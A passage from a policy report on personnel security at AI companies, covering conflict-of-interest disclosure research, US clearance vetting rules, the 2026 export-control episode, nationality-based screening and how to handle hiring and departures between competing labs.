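In *Nothing to Declare*, Sah and Loewenstein (2014) repeated the result with 97 pairs of people. The adviser in each pair knew that a large grid held 409 filled dots, and the other person had to guess the number after seeing only a small corner of it. Advisers earned $5 if the guess was too high and $10 if it was at least 100 dots too high. Their advice averaged 29 dots too high when their incentive was secret and 92 when they had to disclose it. The guesses averaged 14 dots too high without disclosure and 100 with it, even though people trusted advisers less after a disclosure.

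The researchers then let another 101 advisers choose how they were paid. They could take $5 for an accurate guess, which removed the conflict, or $10 for a guess that was at least 100 dots too high. The share who took the conflicted payment was 63% when they could keep the choice secret and 33% when they had to disclose it. Advice improved on average because fewer advisers had a conflict, and the share of guesses within ten dots of the truth rose from 14% to 35%.

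In a third experiment, with 248 university alumni as advisers, 39% accepted the conflict if it would stay secret and 16% if they had to disclose it. In a further group, who could choose whether to disclose but knew the other person would learn of a refusal, 23% accepted the conflict, not significantly different from the 16% under compulsory disclosure.

Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, are sceptical of laboratory results in which disclosure helps. They argue that disclosure works best in experiments that make it unrealistically clear that the adviser is lying. Real conflicts are usually less clear, and Ines may never notice that she has told Tom anything.

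These results only partly carry over to secrecy. In the experiments, the people who heard the disclosure could only guess how far to discount the advice, and they discounted it too little. A conflicts office that hears about Tom can change what Ines sees, so that mistake has no close equivalent at an AI company.

Having reported Tom, Ines may feel morally permitted to be less careful on the phone, as if any remaining risk were her employer's problem. The written reminder is an easy precaution against this. Sah (2019), in *Conflict of interest disclosure as a reminder of professional norms*, found that disclosure could reduce bias when people thought the norm was to put clients first, but increase it when they thought the norm was to put themselves first. A company that asks about ties should therefore explain in the same message what it expects staff to keep secret.

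The finding that people avoid conflicts they must disclose applies best to outside work and investments. An engineer may decide that an advisory role is not worth the trouble of reporting it. But few people will leave a partner to avoid disclosing the relationship, and an employer should not want them to.

The stakes in these experiments were gift cards worth a few dollars, and advisers with a conflict could not lie about it. They either disclosed their payment truthfully or, in one group, openly declined to. AI company staff can say nothing about a conflict, and the experiments do not measure how many would.

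### Rules in other professions

Several professions have long dealt with people whose private ties could affect their work or expose a secret.

| Profession | Ties that count | Who learns of them | Usual result |
|---|---|---|---|
| US auditors | A family member's shares in a client, or a senior finance job there | The accounting firm | The auditor leaves the audit or the family sells the shares |
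| US lawyers | Relatives, partners and close friends acting for the other side | The clients | The clients consent or another lawyer takes over |
| Bankers | Work for competing clients | The bank's compliance staff | Separate teams |
| Researchers with US federal funding | Other jobs, appointments and funding | The funding agency | The agency takes them into account or rejects the application |

Auditors have the strictest rule on financial ties. Under the Securities and Exchange Commission's rules, people who work on an audit may not own any shares in the client, and neither may their spouses, partners or dependants. A complete ban is easy to understand and costs the family little because they can buy other shares. AI companies could copy this rule for staff with the most sensitive access.

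Lawyers offer the closest comparison because their rules protect secrets as well as impartiality. Under the American Bar Association's model rules, a lawyer ordinarily may not oppose another lawyer who is their spouse, parent, child or sibling unless each client gives informed consent. In a 2020 ethics opinion, the association advised lawyers to treat a partner they live with like a spouse and to disclose close friendships with opposing counsel, but not mere acquaintances. The restriction normally applies only to the lawyer concerned, so a colleague at the same firm can take the case. For an AI company, this supports moving Ines rather than breaking up her team. But unlike a lawsuit, which has two named sides and eventually ends, competition between two AI companies on the same problems may last for years.

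Banks use information barriers, which separate teams' files, offices and reporting lines. Compliance staff normally approve and record any exception. Banks put barriers between the teams working for OpenAI and Anthropic partly because executives at both companies had pressed their advisers for insight into the other's plans, according to a Reuters report in Daily Sabah's *Anthropic vs. OpenAI* (2026). An AI company's leaders could undermine their own disclosure rule in the same way, for example by asking Tom what his girlfriend's team is working on. They should explicitly forbid such questions.

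Disclosure depends heavily on clear forms, as the rules on US research funding show. A presidential memorandum of January 2021, NSPM-33, required agencies to make applicants disclose their jobs, appointments and other support, including participation in foreign talent programmes. Penalties range from a rejected application to prosecution. The memorandum covers professional connections and money, while government staff with security clearances must report much more.

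In January 2022 prosecutors dropped charges against an MIT professor accused of hiding links to China from the Department of Energy. Department officials had reportedly said that he did not have to disclose them. An AI company should check that its disclosure questions covered a tie before it punishes anyone for not reporting it.

### What AI companies publish about conflicts

AI companies' public documents cover directors and money in more detail than researchers and relationships. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed before its stock market listing, describes a trust that can elect a majority of the company's directors. The trustees are supposed to be "financially disinterested". A trustee who lives with a competitor's head of research could meet that requirement, because it concerns money.

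American securities law requires listed companies to disclose transactions above $120,000 in which a director, an executive officer or a member of their immediate family has a material interest. "Immediate family" includes anyone who shares their home, other than tenants and employees. But the requirement covers dealings with the company itself, so investors would not learn from it that an executive's partner works for a competitor.

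Anthropic applied to list its shares on Nasdaq, which requires every listed company to publish a code of conduct for all employees. The code must address conflicts "between personal and professional relationships", a phrase from the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. The company can decide how much detail to include.

Google's published code has for years told staff to avoid jobs, advisory positions and board seats at competitors where these could affect their judgement, and to stay out of Google's dealings with companies connected to a partner, relative or close friend. Under the code, having a partner at a competitor is not in itself a conflict. This approach is sensible for preventing biased business decisions, but a researcher can leak a training method without making any such decision. The code also tells staff who have a sensitive relationship to take the matter to both their manager and an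 ethics team. OpenAI's 2018 charter is much vaguer, promising to minimise conflicts of interest among employees and stakeholders.

Ordinary workplace dating policies generally don't require staff to disclose ties to a competitor's employees. Most apply only to managers and their subordinates, according to a legal overview from the University of Alabama in Huntsville. Ines could follow such a policy without mentioning Tom.

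### Legal limits on asking

Many leading American AI companies are based in California, whose constitution protects privacy against private employers as well as the government. Courts there consider how much privacy the employee could reasonably expect, how serious the intrusion was and what legitimate interest the employer had.

Employers have won some of these cases. Law firm Proskauer's summary, *Ortiz v. Los Angeles Police Relief Ass'n* (2002), describes an administrator who had access to police officers' home addresses and medical histories and became engaged to a man in prison. Her employer told her to end the relationship or resign, and dismissed her when she refused. The Court of Appeal sided with the employer. The decision helps companies that hold dangerous information, but a leaked address could have put an officer's life at risk, which is a much stronger reason to restrict a relationship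 than most AI companies would have.

Proskauer's *Barbee v. Household Auto. Fin. Corp* (2004) concerns a sales manager who lost his job over a relationship with a subordinate. He relied partly on a section of California's Labor Code about "lawful conduct occurring during nonworking hours away from the employer's premises", but the court held that it did not help him. His employer had a written conflict of interest policy, and ECJ's *Termination Of Supervising Employee For Dating A Subordinate* explains that this advance notice reduced the privacy he could expect.

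Rulon-Miller won largely because IBM had broken its own promises. Its former chairman, Thomas Watson Jr, had told managers in a memo to act on off-duty behaviour only when it harmed the company's legitimate interests, and the court treated the policy as part of her contract. In 1988 California's supreme court restricted the damages available for breaching an employer's duty of good faith, so a similar claim might now be worth less. But an AI company would still be unwise to question staff about their partners if it has promised them privacy in its policies.

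None of these cases involved a researcher with valuable secrets and a partner at a competitor. A company that asked Ines about Tom under a published rule, and only because of her access, would probably be fairly safe. One that dismissed her for living with him before considering a recusal or another project would be taking a real risk.

California also bans employment discrimination based on marital status and sexual orientation. The questions should therefore apply equally to spouses, unmarried partners and housemates. This also makes sense for security, because any of them can overhear Ines. State regulations let employers keep married colleagues in separate departments if their work creates potential conflicts of interest, but those rules address couples who share an employer. The company should never ask about a partner's sex or nationality.

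Employers covered by California's privacy law must also tell staff what personal information they collect. Anthropic's privacy notice for employees and contractors lists home addresses and previous jobs, for example. A company that starts recording ties to competitors should update its notice first.

### When rules push ties into hiding

The most serious practical objection to a disclosure rule is that it may lead people to conceal their relationships. Ines might expect a 50% chance of losing her project if she discloses her relationship with Tom, and a 10% chance that her employer will find out if she doesn't. If she cared only about her own interests, she would disclose it only if the penalty for concealment were more than five times as bad as losing the project. Even dismissal may not be that bad for a researcher whom several competitors want to hire.

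If reporting a tie carried only a 2% chance of losing a project, a penalty for hiding it one-fifth as bad as that loss would be enough to encourage disclosure. A company can therefore get more honesty by responding mildly to the ties staff report than by threatening severe punishment for hiding them. It could also try to find more hidden ties, but that would mean searching social media or encouraging gossip, which would give staff even more reason to be secretive.

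Under a mild approach, some people will keep access that a stricter company would have removed. Someone who has already decided to leak won't report the tie, however mild or strict the rules are. But strict rules would also discourage reporting by couples like Ines and Tom, who might have followed sensible advice about working at home if someone had given it to them.

Staff will judge the rule by its results, which they normally cannot see. The conflicts office could publish yearly totals, such as 60 ties reported, of which 52 led to a record or a reminder, seven to recusal and one to reassignment. It should combine categories if a small number would identify someone. If the totals show that most people who report a tie carry on with their work, someone with a partner at a competitor has less reason to hide the relationship.

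## Vetting staff with methods from defence

A disclosure rule depends on people telling the truth. Before governments give people access to military secrets, they investigate what those people disclose, and they keep checking afterwards. These checks on whether someone can be trusted with access are called vetting, and several proposals from 2026 would extend the American government's version to AI companies. Its criteria are public and more careful than most employers' own. But it mainly looks for foreign influence, so investigators would have little interest in Tom.

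### How someone gets an American security clearance

A person can apply for a clearance only if a government agency, or a contractor that holds a clearance for its premises, sponsors them for a job that needs one. The two most common levels are Secret and Top Secret.

The applicant then fills in a long questionnaire about homes, jobs, relatives, foreign contacts, debts, drug use and criminal record. Investigators compare the answers with police, credit and employment records. For Top Secret, they also interview the applicant and people who know them. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) carries out most of these investigations.

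In the next step, adjudication, officials use written criteria to decide whether the investigators' findings should affect access. The Director of National Intelligence, who sets clearance policy as the Security Executive Agent, published these criteria in the *National Security Adjudicative Guidelines* (2017), usually known as Directive 4. Each of the 13 guidelines lists facts that raise a concern and facts that can ease it.

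| Guideline | Example of a concern | Example of what can ease it |
|---|---|---|
| A. Allegiance | Supporting espionage against the United States | Leaving a group on learning of its unlawful aims |
| B. Foreign influence | A relative through whom a foreign state could apply pressure | Casual and infrequent contact |
| C. Foreign preference | Hiding a foreign passport | Citizenship that comes only from parents or birthplace |
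| D. Sexual behaviour | Conduct that exposes someone to coercion | The conduct is private, consensual and discreet |
| E. Personal conduct | Lying on the questionnaire | Correcting the lie before anyone raises it |
| F. Finances | Unpaid debts or unexplained wealth | Debts from illness or job loss, handled responsibly |
| G. Alcohol | Drink-driving | Treatment followed by a lasting change |
| H. Drugs | Illegal drug use | Abstinence and a signed promise to continue |
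| I. Psychological conditions | Ignoring a prescribed treatment plan | A condition that treatment keeps under control |
| J. Criminal conduct | A pattern of minor offences | Time and evidence of rehabilitation |
| K. Handling protected information | Telling secrets to a friend | A single accidental slip, promptly reported |
| L. Outside activities | An outside job that the person failed to report | Giving up the job on learning that it conflicts |
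| M. Information technology | Entering a computer system without permission | Minor misuse meant only to get work done |

Under the "whole-person concept", adjudicators weigh favourable facts as well as unfavourable ones, rather than adding up points. They consider how serious and recent the conduct was, how old the person was at the time, and whether it leaves them open to pressure. One serious concern or several small ones can be enough for a refusal. If the adjudicator is still unsure, "any doubt" counts against the applicant.

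Directive 4 allows an adjudicator to approve someone with a warning, or on conditions such as extra monitoring, restricted access or regular financial statements. When a concern arises about someone who already has a clearance, the adjudicator considers whether that person volunteered the information and answered questions truthfully. These are good features for an AI company to copy because they give staff a reason to disclose their ties.

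### Reporting duties and continuous vetting

People with security clearances have to report changes in their lives. The Security Executive Agent's *Reporting Requirements for Personnel with Access to Classified Information* (2017), or Directive 3, requires them to report foreign travel and any continuing relationship with a foreign national that involves affection, personal obligation or intimate contact. They don't have to report casual public contact.

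People with Top Secret access must also report a marriage, a foreign housemate who stays more than 30 days, an unusual gain of $10,000 or more, and any cohabitant. A cohabitant is someone who lives with the person and shares "bonds of affection, obligation, or other commitment" with them, which excludes an ordinary housemate.

Directive 3 also requires people to report one another, for example for alcohol abuse, unexplained wealth or apparent mental health problems that might affect their ability to protect secrets. An AI company should leave out this requirement, because the reports would mostly be gossip.

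Until recently, investigators repeated the whole process every few years. Continuous vetting replaces this with automated record checks, which alert security staff to changes such as a new arrest. About 984,000 of the people enrolled, roughly a quarter, work for contractors, according to ClearanceJobs, a news and recruitment site for people with clearances.

Someone still has to investigate each alert. The Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report Supplemental Metrics* (2026) records that the number of alerts awaiting further investigation at DCSA rose from 9,000 to 27,000 in one quarter. Contractors complained that an open alert could keep someone from moving to a new project for an unknown length of time, even while that person kept working in a trusted job. An AI company that buys a similar service should first decide who will resolve the alerts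 and by when.

### An appeal over a marriage

Someone who faces the refusal or loss of a clearance normally receives written reasons and a chance to answer them. A contractor's employee can ask for a hearing before an administrative judge and then go to an appeal board. The courts offer little beyond that, because the US Supreme Court held in *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988) that nobody has a right to a clearance and that judges should generally not review the merits of a refusal.

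Mahmoud Hegab, a budget analyst at the US National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, told the agency that he had married since his background investigation. It investigated again and revoked his clearance, partly because of his wife's involvement with organisations concerned with foreign political issues. Hegab responded with evidence that resolved some of the agency's concerns, but not that one. He sued, alleging that the agency had really objected to his wife's religion and lawful speech. In *Hegab v. Long* (2013), a federal appeal court ruled that it could not review the revocation.

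The case shows how easing a concern works in practice. The agency listed its concerns separately, and Hegab could answer each with facts about his wife and himself. But he could not remove the last one unless she changed her own lawful activities. He had also reported the marriage himself, so colleagues who heard about the case might well have decided it was safer to keep quiet. An AI company needs to know about a partner's job, such as Tom's, but it should avoid making anyone's access depend on what their partner believes or whom their partner supports.

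### Time, cost and the unfinished reforms

An initial Top Secret clearance for a contractor's employee takes 243 days on average, according to figures the US Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency gave to ClearanceJobs and others at an industry meeting in 2026. Starting the case takes 20 days, the investigation 97 and adjudication 126. A Secret clearance takes 197 days, including 117 for adjudication. Hiring more investigators would therefore speed up a stage that accounts for less than half of the wait.

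It is hard to tell whether the process is getting faster. The government used to publish averages for the fastest 90% of cases, but in 2026 it switched to averages for all cases. The change raises the latest figure for Top Secret clearance investigations from 67 days to 82, according to the Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* (2026). GAO, Congress's auditor, also found inaccuracies in the 2024 statistics, some caused by a calculation error at DCSA.

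Price is a smaller obstacle. DCSA (2025) charges other government agencies $5,890 for a Top Secret clearance investigation and $455 for a Secret one. Continuous vetting starts at $6.95 per person per month. If an AI company could buy these services at the same rates for 300 people with sensitive access, it would pay about $1.8 million for Top Secret investigations and $25,000 a year for continuous vetting, a tiny fraction of the cost of training a frontier model.

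The delay would hurt more, because in eight months a rival may have independently found the training method that the new employee was meant to work on. Government agencies reduce the problem by letting people start after a preliminary check of forms, fingerprints and the most informative records. According to the Performance Accountability Council, about 80% of workers do not have to wait for a final decision, but this figure is based on incomplete data and includes people whose jobs involve no secrets. An AI company could similarly give new employees ordinary work until their checks are complete.

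The council's quarterly reports don't include the number of applicants the government refuses. The share refused is generally thought to be a few per cent at most. Even an exact figure would be hard to interpret, because employers tend to sponsor people they expect to pass, and some applicants withdraw when a problem emerges.

The government has made some progress in reforming its vetting since 2018, under a programme called Trusted Workforce 2.0. In April 2026 the FBI became the first agency to carry out investigations under new standards, and at the end of June DCSA stopped offering periodic reinvestigations, with a few exceptions. But a questionnaire meant to replace three forms that are more than 30 years old collected only a little over 300 responses in the quarter. The Performance Accountability Council rated its own progress on managing risk as "Poor", mainly because improvements to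 continuous vetting were late. The last groups are not due to join continuous vetting until September 2028.

The number of investigations pending at DCSA also rose from 98,000 in January 2026 to more than 152,000 by the third fiscal quarter, which ended in June. If AI companies sent it thousands of researchers to vet, the delays would probably get worse for everyone.

### Why Tom would barely register

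Suppose Ines had a Top Secret clearance. She would have to report that she lives with Tom, because they are a couple. On the form, she would have to give his name, citizenship, date and place of birth, and how long they had been in contact. She would not have to say where he works, and Directive 3 requires a partner's occupation only if the partner is a foreign national. If Ines had only a Secret clearance and Tom were American, she would not have to report him. She also would not have to report him if he were just an American housemate, whatever her clearance.

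The adjudication guidelines have the same gap. Guideline B covers shared living quarters "regardless of citizenship status", but only when the relationship increases the risk of pressure or inducement from abroad. An American who works for an American competitor creates no such risk unless a foreign intelligence service has recruited or pressured him.

Other guidelines would apply only if Ines did something more. If she advised an American start-up, Guideline L might cover it, since its list of outside activities includes work for domestic organisations that analyse or discuss "protected technology". If she lied about Tom to a security officer, or broke a written commitment her employer required as a condition of her job, that would raise a concern under Guideline E. Guideline K treats a company's proprietary information as protected, so it would apply if she told Tom about the data mixture,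 but only after the secret had leaked.

An AI company that adopted the defence vetting system unchanged would therefore learn about Ines's drinking, debts and relatives abroad, but could still miss her tie to someone at a competing company, which is the one fact that affects where she should take her calls.

It could do better by borrowing the structure of Guideline B and replacing "foreign" with "competing". The concern would then be a connection to a competitor that creates a conflict between Ines's duty to protect information and her wish to help someone. The facts that ease the concern also carry over well. Tom's job may have little to do with Ines's, the contact may be casual, or she may have reported it promptly.

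The defence rule that any doubt is resolved against the employee does not suit AI companies. There is nearly always some doubt when a researcher's partner works for a competitor, so a company that followed the rule would remove access from almost everyone who reported such a tie, and staff would soon stop reporting them. For most commercial secrets, the company should instead have to explain why a milder measure would not be enough before removing access.

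### Spies who had clearances

Vetting also misses people it was designed to find. Aldrich Ames, the CIA officer who passed his polygraph tests, began selling secrets to the Soviet Union in 1985. He later paid $540,000 in cash for a house. Unexplained wealth is a classic warning sign, but colleagues accepted his story that the money came from his wife's family. The FBI did not arrest him until 1994.

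Robert Hanssen spied for Moscow from inside the FBI, with interruptions, between 1979 and 2001. In 1990 his brother-in-law, also an FBI agent, reportedly raised concerns about him with a superior, partly because Hanssen had unexplained cash, but the bureau did not follow up.

A more recent leak came from Jack Teixeira, a member of the Massachusetts Air National Guard who was not a foreign spy. He had a Top Secret clearance when he posted classified documents to an online chat group in 2022 and 2023. The Air Force's inspector general found that some people in his unit knew he had been looking at intelligence he did not need but failed to report everything they knew, some because they feared that security officials would overreact. If they had reported it all, the Air Force could probably have stopped him months earlier.

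In each of these cases, someone had already noticed something odd. Responding to that promptly and proportionately would have helped more than asking more intrusive questions at the start. The cases don't show that vetting is useless, because nobody can count the would-be spies it deterred or rejected. But an AI company will usually gain more from a security team that staff trust than from a longer questionnaire.

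### The June 2026 directive

In June 2026 the American government briefly used nationality alone to decide who could use two AI models. On 12 June, three days after Anthropic launched Fable 5, the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order covered foreign nationals anywhere, including inside the United States, and explicitly included "foreign national Anthropic employees", according to *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a commentary from the British defence think tank RUSI.

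RUSI attributes the order partly to a disagreement over a suspected "jailbreak", a way to get round a model's safeguards. The order was not a response to any reported leak by Anthropic's staff.

Anthropic could not screen its users by nationality, so it disabled both models for everyone (Fortune, 2026). On 26 June the government let the company restore Mythos 5 for selected government organisations. The government lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them.

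The order applied an old rule in a new way. Under American export law, releasing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States counts as an export to that person's country, known as a "deemed export". Chipmakers, aerospace companies and universities have worked with the rule for decades. They train staff, keep records and write technology control plans that specify who can see what.

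Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* (2026) notes that the government could take similar action against any company's next model. It also cites a report in The Information that officials had earlier considered barring foreign employees of American AI companies from frontier models, until the industry objected. An AI company should therefore be able to restrict one group's access to one model without blocking everyone else.

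### Nationality is a poor substitute for conduct

A hostile government can put pressure on its own citizens abroad, however loyal they are to their employer, for example by threatening their parents. This is the argument for considering nationality, but the danger comes from having relatives within the government's reach, which a naturalised American may have and a foreign colleague may not. A rule about nationality would also have missed Ames, Hanssen and Teixeira, who were all Americans, and would do nothing about most ties between American AI companies.

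An AI company that excluded foreign nationals would also lose many of its best people, and some would take what they know to competitors abroad. About 70% of leading AI researchers in the United States were foreign-born or foreign-educated as of July 2023, according to research that Just Security cites.

The China Initiative gives some idea of what can go wrong. The Justice Department launched it in November 2018 to combat economic espionage and trade secret theft linked to China. In December 2021 *MIT Technology Review* counted 77 cases, of which only about a quarter included charges of either crime. In many of the others, prosecutors accused academics of not telling American funding bodies about their ties to China. Nearly 90% of the defendants were of Chinese heritage. Only about a quarter of all defendants had been convicted, partly because some cases were still open and some defendants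 were out of reach in China.

Some of the academic cases ended without a conviction. Prosecutors dropped the case against an MIT professor in January 2022. Anming Hu, an engineering professor at the University of Tennessee, went on trial on charges of hiding links to a Beijing university from NASA. The jury could not agree on a verdict, and the judge acquitted him in September 2021.

The department ended the initiative in February 2022. Matthew Olsen, the official in charge of national security cases, said he had found no evidence of biased prosecutions, but that grouping the cases under one name had contributed to a harmful perception of bias. That perception matters for security as well as fairness, because a Chinese researcher who expects suspicion is less likely to report an odd approach from a stranger at a conference to an employer.

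Some of the initiative's cases ended in convictions for theft, and a jury has since convicted a former Google engineer of stealing AI secrets for the benefit of China, so the threat was not imaginary. But investigators should start from what someone did, such as copying files or hiding a contract, and treat a foreign connection as one fact among others.

In the United States, Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 bans employment discrimination based on national origin, race or religion. The Immigration and Nationality Act bars most employers from rejecting or dismissing citizens, refugees, people with asylum and many permanent residents because of their citizenship status. That act makes exceptions for jobs where a law, regulation or government contract requires a restriction, and Title VII makes one for national security requirements.

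The exceptions are narrower than some employers assume. Export rules treat permanent residents, refugees and people with asylum much like citizens. In 2023, General Motors paid a $365,000 penalty to settle allegations that it had cited export compliance to demand unnecessary documents from non-citizen employees. While the June directive was in force, it gave Anthropic a legal reason to keep foreign staff away from two models, but it would not have justified refusing to hire foreigners or keeping them out of unrelated meetings.

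Directive 4, which sets clearance policy, rules out discrimination by national origin but instructs adjudicators to consider the citizenship and country of applicants' relatives. For some countries, considering relatives in this way can be hard to separate from discriminating by national origin. Defence rules for sharing military technology with foreign companies are a better model in one respect. According to Just Security, they let certain companies screen employees for "substantive contacts" with particular countries, such as regular travel or continuing business ties, instead of excluding them for their nationality.

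### Proposals for AI companies

Gekker and colleagues ranked enhanced government background checks for AI staff tenth among security measures for cost-effectiveness, but not in the top ten for importance. They write that the government could either extend formal clearances to AI researchers in sensitive roles or run selected checks, for example for links to foreign intelligence services, without issuing a clearance.

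The one large advantage of formal clearances is that a company with cleared staff can receive classified warnings about who is trying to steal its secrets. But only a few people, such as the head of security and some executives, need clearances for this. Clearances normally go only to American citizens, so requiring them for all research staff would amount to a nationality test, with all the problems described above.

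Selected checks look more promising. The White House's National Security Presidential Memorandum of 5 June 2026, NSPM-11, gave the Pentagon, the Energy Department and the intelligence agencies until 3 October to build partnerships with "willing" companies to secure advanced AI. According to the law firm Crowell & Moring, the kinds of support the memorandum mentions include threat intelligence, joint security tests and help with personnel vetting. The memorandum does not require companies to vet anyone.

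Government help could also avoid a legal difficulty. If an employer in California hires an outside firm to write an investigative report on someone, state law requires the employer to explain the inquiry, get written permission and offer the person a copy. Tom Lyons of the 2430 Group, which works against economic espionage, told a Senate committee that companies should not have to share a counterintelligence assessment with a job candidate. Just Security suggests that the government could keep the sensitive information and send the company only a recommendation.

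Withholding the reasons for a recommendation would protect the government's sources, but an innocent person could lose a job over a mistake they never get to correct, perhaps because they were confused with someone of the same name. Even people who lose a security clearance normally receive written reasons. An AI company should at least insist on an appeal to someone who can see the evidence, and should not treat a recommendation as proof of wrongdoing.

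Most vetting at an AI company doesn't require secret information. Just Security proposes stricter checks for people whose access could do more damage. For a company with 3,000 staff, the result might look like this (the numbers are invented).

| Access | People | Checks |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary systems | 2,700 | Identity, right to work, previous jobs, sanctions lists |
| Unreleased models, valuable training methods or tests for dangerous abilities | 280 | The same, plus questions about ties to competitors and foreign governments |
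| Ability to copy weights or disable safeguards | 20 | The same, plus references, a financial check and a yearly review |

The identity check may be the most worthwhile. Gekker and colleagues describe North Korean operatives who got remote IT jobs in the United States with stolen identities and AI-generated pictures. Checking original documents in person would stop many such attempts without asking anyone about their private life.

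The 280 people should all answer the same questions about their contacts and money. Financial checks are appropriate only for the smallest group. California restricts employers' use of credit reports but makes an exception for certain jobs with access to trade secrets. A debt should lead to a conversation rather than a refusal. Gekker and colleagues mention that government investigations also examine patterns of mental health treatment. AI companies should leave these out, because the Americans with Disabilities Act limits medical questions from employers, and people who fear losing their access may stop seeing a doctor.

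Companies that keep these tiers small will find vetting much easier. If 1,000 people can copy the weights, the company must either investigate the private lives of all of them or settle for shallow checks.

### When the concern is about the chief executive

Vetting is hardest to apply to the people at the top. Suppose the board of an AI company hears that its chief executive is in a relationship with someone suspected of working for a foreign intelligence service. The chief executive says the suspicion is false, and nobody has evidence that a secret has leaked.

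Under Directive 4, an adjudicator would treat this as a question of foreign influence and ask what kind of relationship it is, whether the chief executive had reported it when required, and whether it could expose them to pressure.

A company's board has no such written criteria unless it adopts some, and it usually can't see classified evidence. If officials said the chief executive posed no security risk, the board would have to rely on their judgement.

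Unlike a junior engineer, a chief executive can't easily move to another project while someone looks into a concern, and the security staff who would normally investigate report to the chief executive. An AI company's board should therefore decide in advance which director would handle such a case, which outside lawyer would investigate, whom to contact in the government, and which secrets the chief executive could work without seeing for a few weeks.

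## Hiring from competitors and handling departures

Many of an AI company's staff will eventually leave for a competitor, however carefully the company vets them, and they will take what they remember with them. Suppose Ines applies for a job at Tom's company. It wants her skills but should not want her employer's secrets. Her employer wants to protect those secrets without treating her as a thief.

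Departing employees often misunderstand what they may keep. The Sedona Conference's *Commentary on Protecting Trade Secrets Throughout The Employment Life Cycle* (2022), a guide by American trade secret specialists, cites a 2009 survey by the security software company Symantec. In the survey, half of the people who had left a job had kept confidential data, and most saw nothing wrong with it. Both companies should explain the rules early enough for Ines to follow them.

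### Interviewing a competitor's employee

Before the interview, Tom's company should tell Ines in writing not to bring or describe anything confidential. Interviewers should then ask about her abilities and avoid her current projects. For example, they can test her skill by asking how she would find out why a training run had become unstable, but they shouldn't ask why her last run failed, because the answer would be a secret. A published model or an invented problem gives them plenty to discuss.

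The Sedona Conference suggests asking candidates a yes-or-no question about whether they know secrets that bear on the new job. If a candidate says yes, the interviewer asks whether they could do the job without using those secrets, but doesn't ask what the secrets are. The candidate should confirm their answer in writing after reading a detailed description of the job, because otherwise they can't know what they are promising.

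These precautions fail if interviewers ignore them. Apple alleges in its lawsuit that OpenAI used internal Apple codenames to extract confidential information from prospective hires, according to Axios. The allegation is unproven, but the technique might work, because candidates who hear a codename may assume the interviewer already knows about the project. An AI company can reduce the temptation to ask for secrets by keeping the directly competing team off the interview panel. Tom should take no part in hiring Ines, and nobody should ask him what she works on.

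If Ines blurts out a result anyway, the interviewer should change the subject, keep the result out of the shared notes and tell the company's lawyers. The worst response would be to send the whole hiring committee a summary that includes it.

### Job talks while the employee still has access

During the talks, Ines has a reason to please Tom's company and can still open her employer's files. In the Thinking Machines case, the talks went on for several weeks. The risk can continue after someone accepts an offer.

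In October 2009 Chris Botticella, an executive at the American baker Bimbo Bakeries, accepted a job at a competitor, but he waited 90 days to tell Bimbo where he was going. In the meantime he attended strategy meetings, and he later said he had dealt with the conflict by not paying attention or trying to forget what he heard. According to the Sedona Conference, he also copied confidential information using at least three external storage devices. Although he had not signed a non-compete agreement, a court temporarily barred him from the new job, and an appeals court upheld the order in 2010.

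The hiring company can do a lot to shorten this period. It should ask Ines to resign soon after accepting and to answer truthfully if her employer asks where she is going. She may have a financial reason to wait, such as shares she will receive only if she stays until April. Tom's company could compensate her for the lost shares so that she doesn't spend three months working for one company while committed to another.

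Her current employer has fewer options. American employees may generally look for another job while they still have one, but they may not use their employer's time, files or secrets to help the next employer. The employer can ask Ines whether she is interviewing, but she usually has no duty to answer, and most people would be foolish to say yes if they might lose their project for it. Before admitting her to a new compartment, the employer could more usefully ask whether there is any reason she would rather not join, because she can then decline without mentioning Tom's company.

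The employer can also log access to its own files, as it should for all staff, and remove access that Ines no longer needs. If she volunteers that she has an offer, the employer can move her off the most sensitive project at the same pay while she decides.

It should not open her private email, even if she has left it logged in on a work laptop, because that may break federal law. It also can't ask Tom's company to agree not to hire each other's staff. The US Justice Department sued six technology companies, including Apple and Google, over such agreements in 2010, and four of the companies later paid $415 million to settle a suit by employees.

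### From resignation to the last day

When Ines resigns, her employer has to decide quickly how much risk her departure poses. The Sedona Conference lists seven questions, including whether the person held a senior role, knows sensitive secrets that can be memorized, is joining a competitor or has tried to hide anything. The more questions are answered yes, the more reason there is to investigate. One question, whether the employee is "untrustworthy", is best left out because it mostly gives managers a way to settle scores. Ines knows valuable methods and is joining a competitor, which is enough to justify ending her research access early but not to justify a forensic search.

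| Step | What the employer should do | What failure looks like |
|---|---|---|
| Close access | End research access on the day of notice, and every other account by the last day | A login to a data supplier's website still works six months later |
| Review recent activity | Check at least 90 days of logs for unusual copying | The reviewer checks only the final week |
| Recover devices | Collect laptops, drives and keys, and preserve their contents | The IT team wipes the laptop before anyone has a question about it |
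| Hold an exit interview | Explain what remains secret and hand over copies of signed agreements | An interviewer reads out a legal script that Ines doesn't understand |
| Check personal storage | Ask where work files might be and agree how to return them | Ines deletes files in a panic, which looks like destroying evidence |
| Send a reminder | Write politely, repeating the duties that still apply | The letter cites a non-compete that is void in her state |

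The 90 days are a compromise, because most of the thefts in CERT's cases happened within a month of the employee's departure, but a substantial minority of the thieves started earlier. Proskauer also recommends that employers block thumb drives, upload services and external email once someone gives notice. That makes sense for research systems, but Ines may still need email to hand over her work.

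The exit interview should distinguish a departing researcher's skills from her employer's secrets. For example, she can use what she has learned about diagnosing unstable training runs, but she can't reveal which data mixture failed or what was in it. Her manager can explain this best, although she may speak more freely to someone from human resources. Goodwin (2017) advises employers to go through the agreement with departing employees and ask about their plans.

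Ines should not sign a statement that she has returned everything unless she has checked. The company can't force her to sign, and it should never hold back her final wages. If it wants to look at her personal laptop, it should ask permission, agree on a narrow search and let her watch. She may refuse because she has something to hide, or because the laptop also contains her medical records.

After she leaves, her old team may still think of her as a colleague and keep telling her things. Someone should remind them that she now works for a competitor, without implying that she did anything wrong. Her old company can also write to Tom's company about the duties she still owes it, but a letter that hints at theft without evidence could lead to a claim for defamation or for interfering with her new job.

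### The first months at the new company

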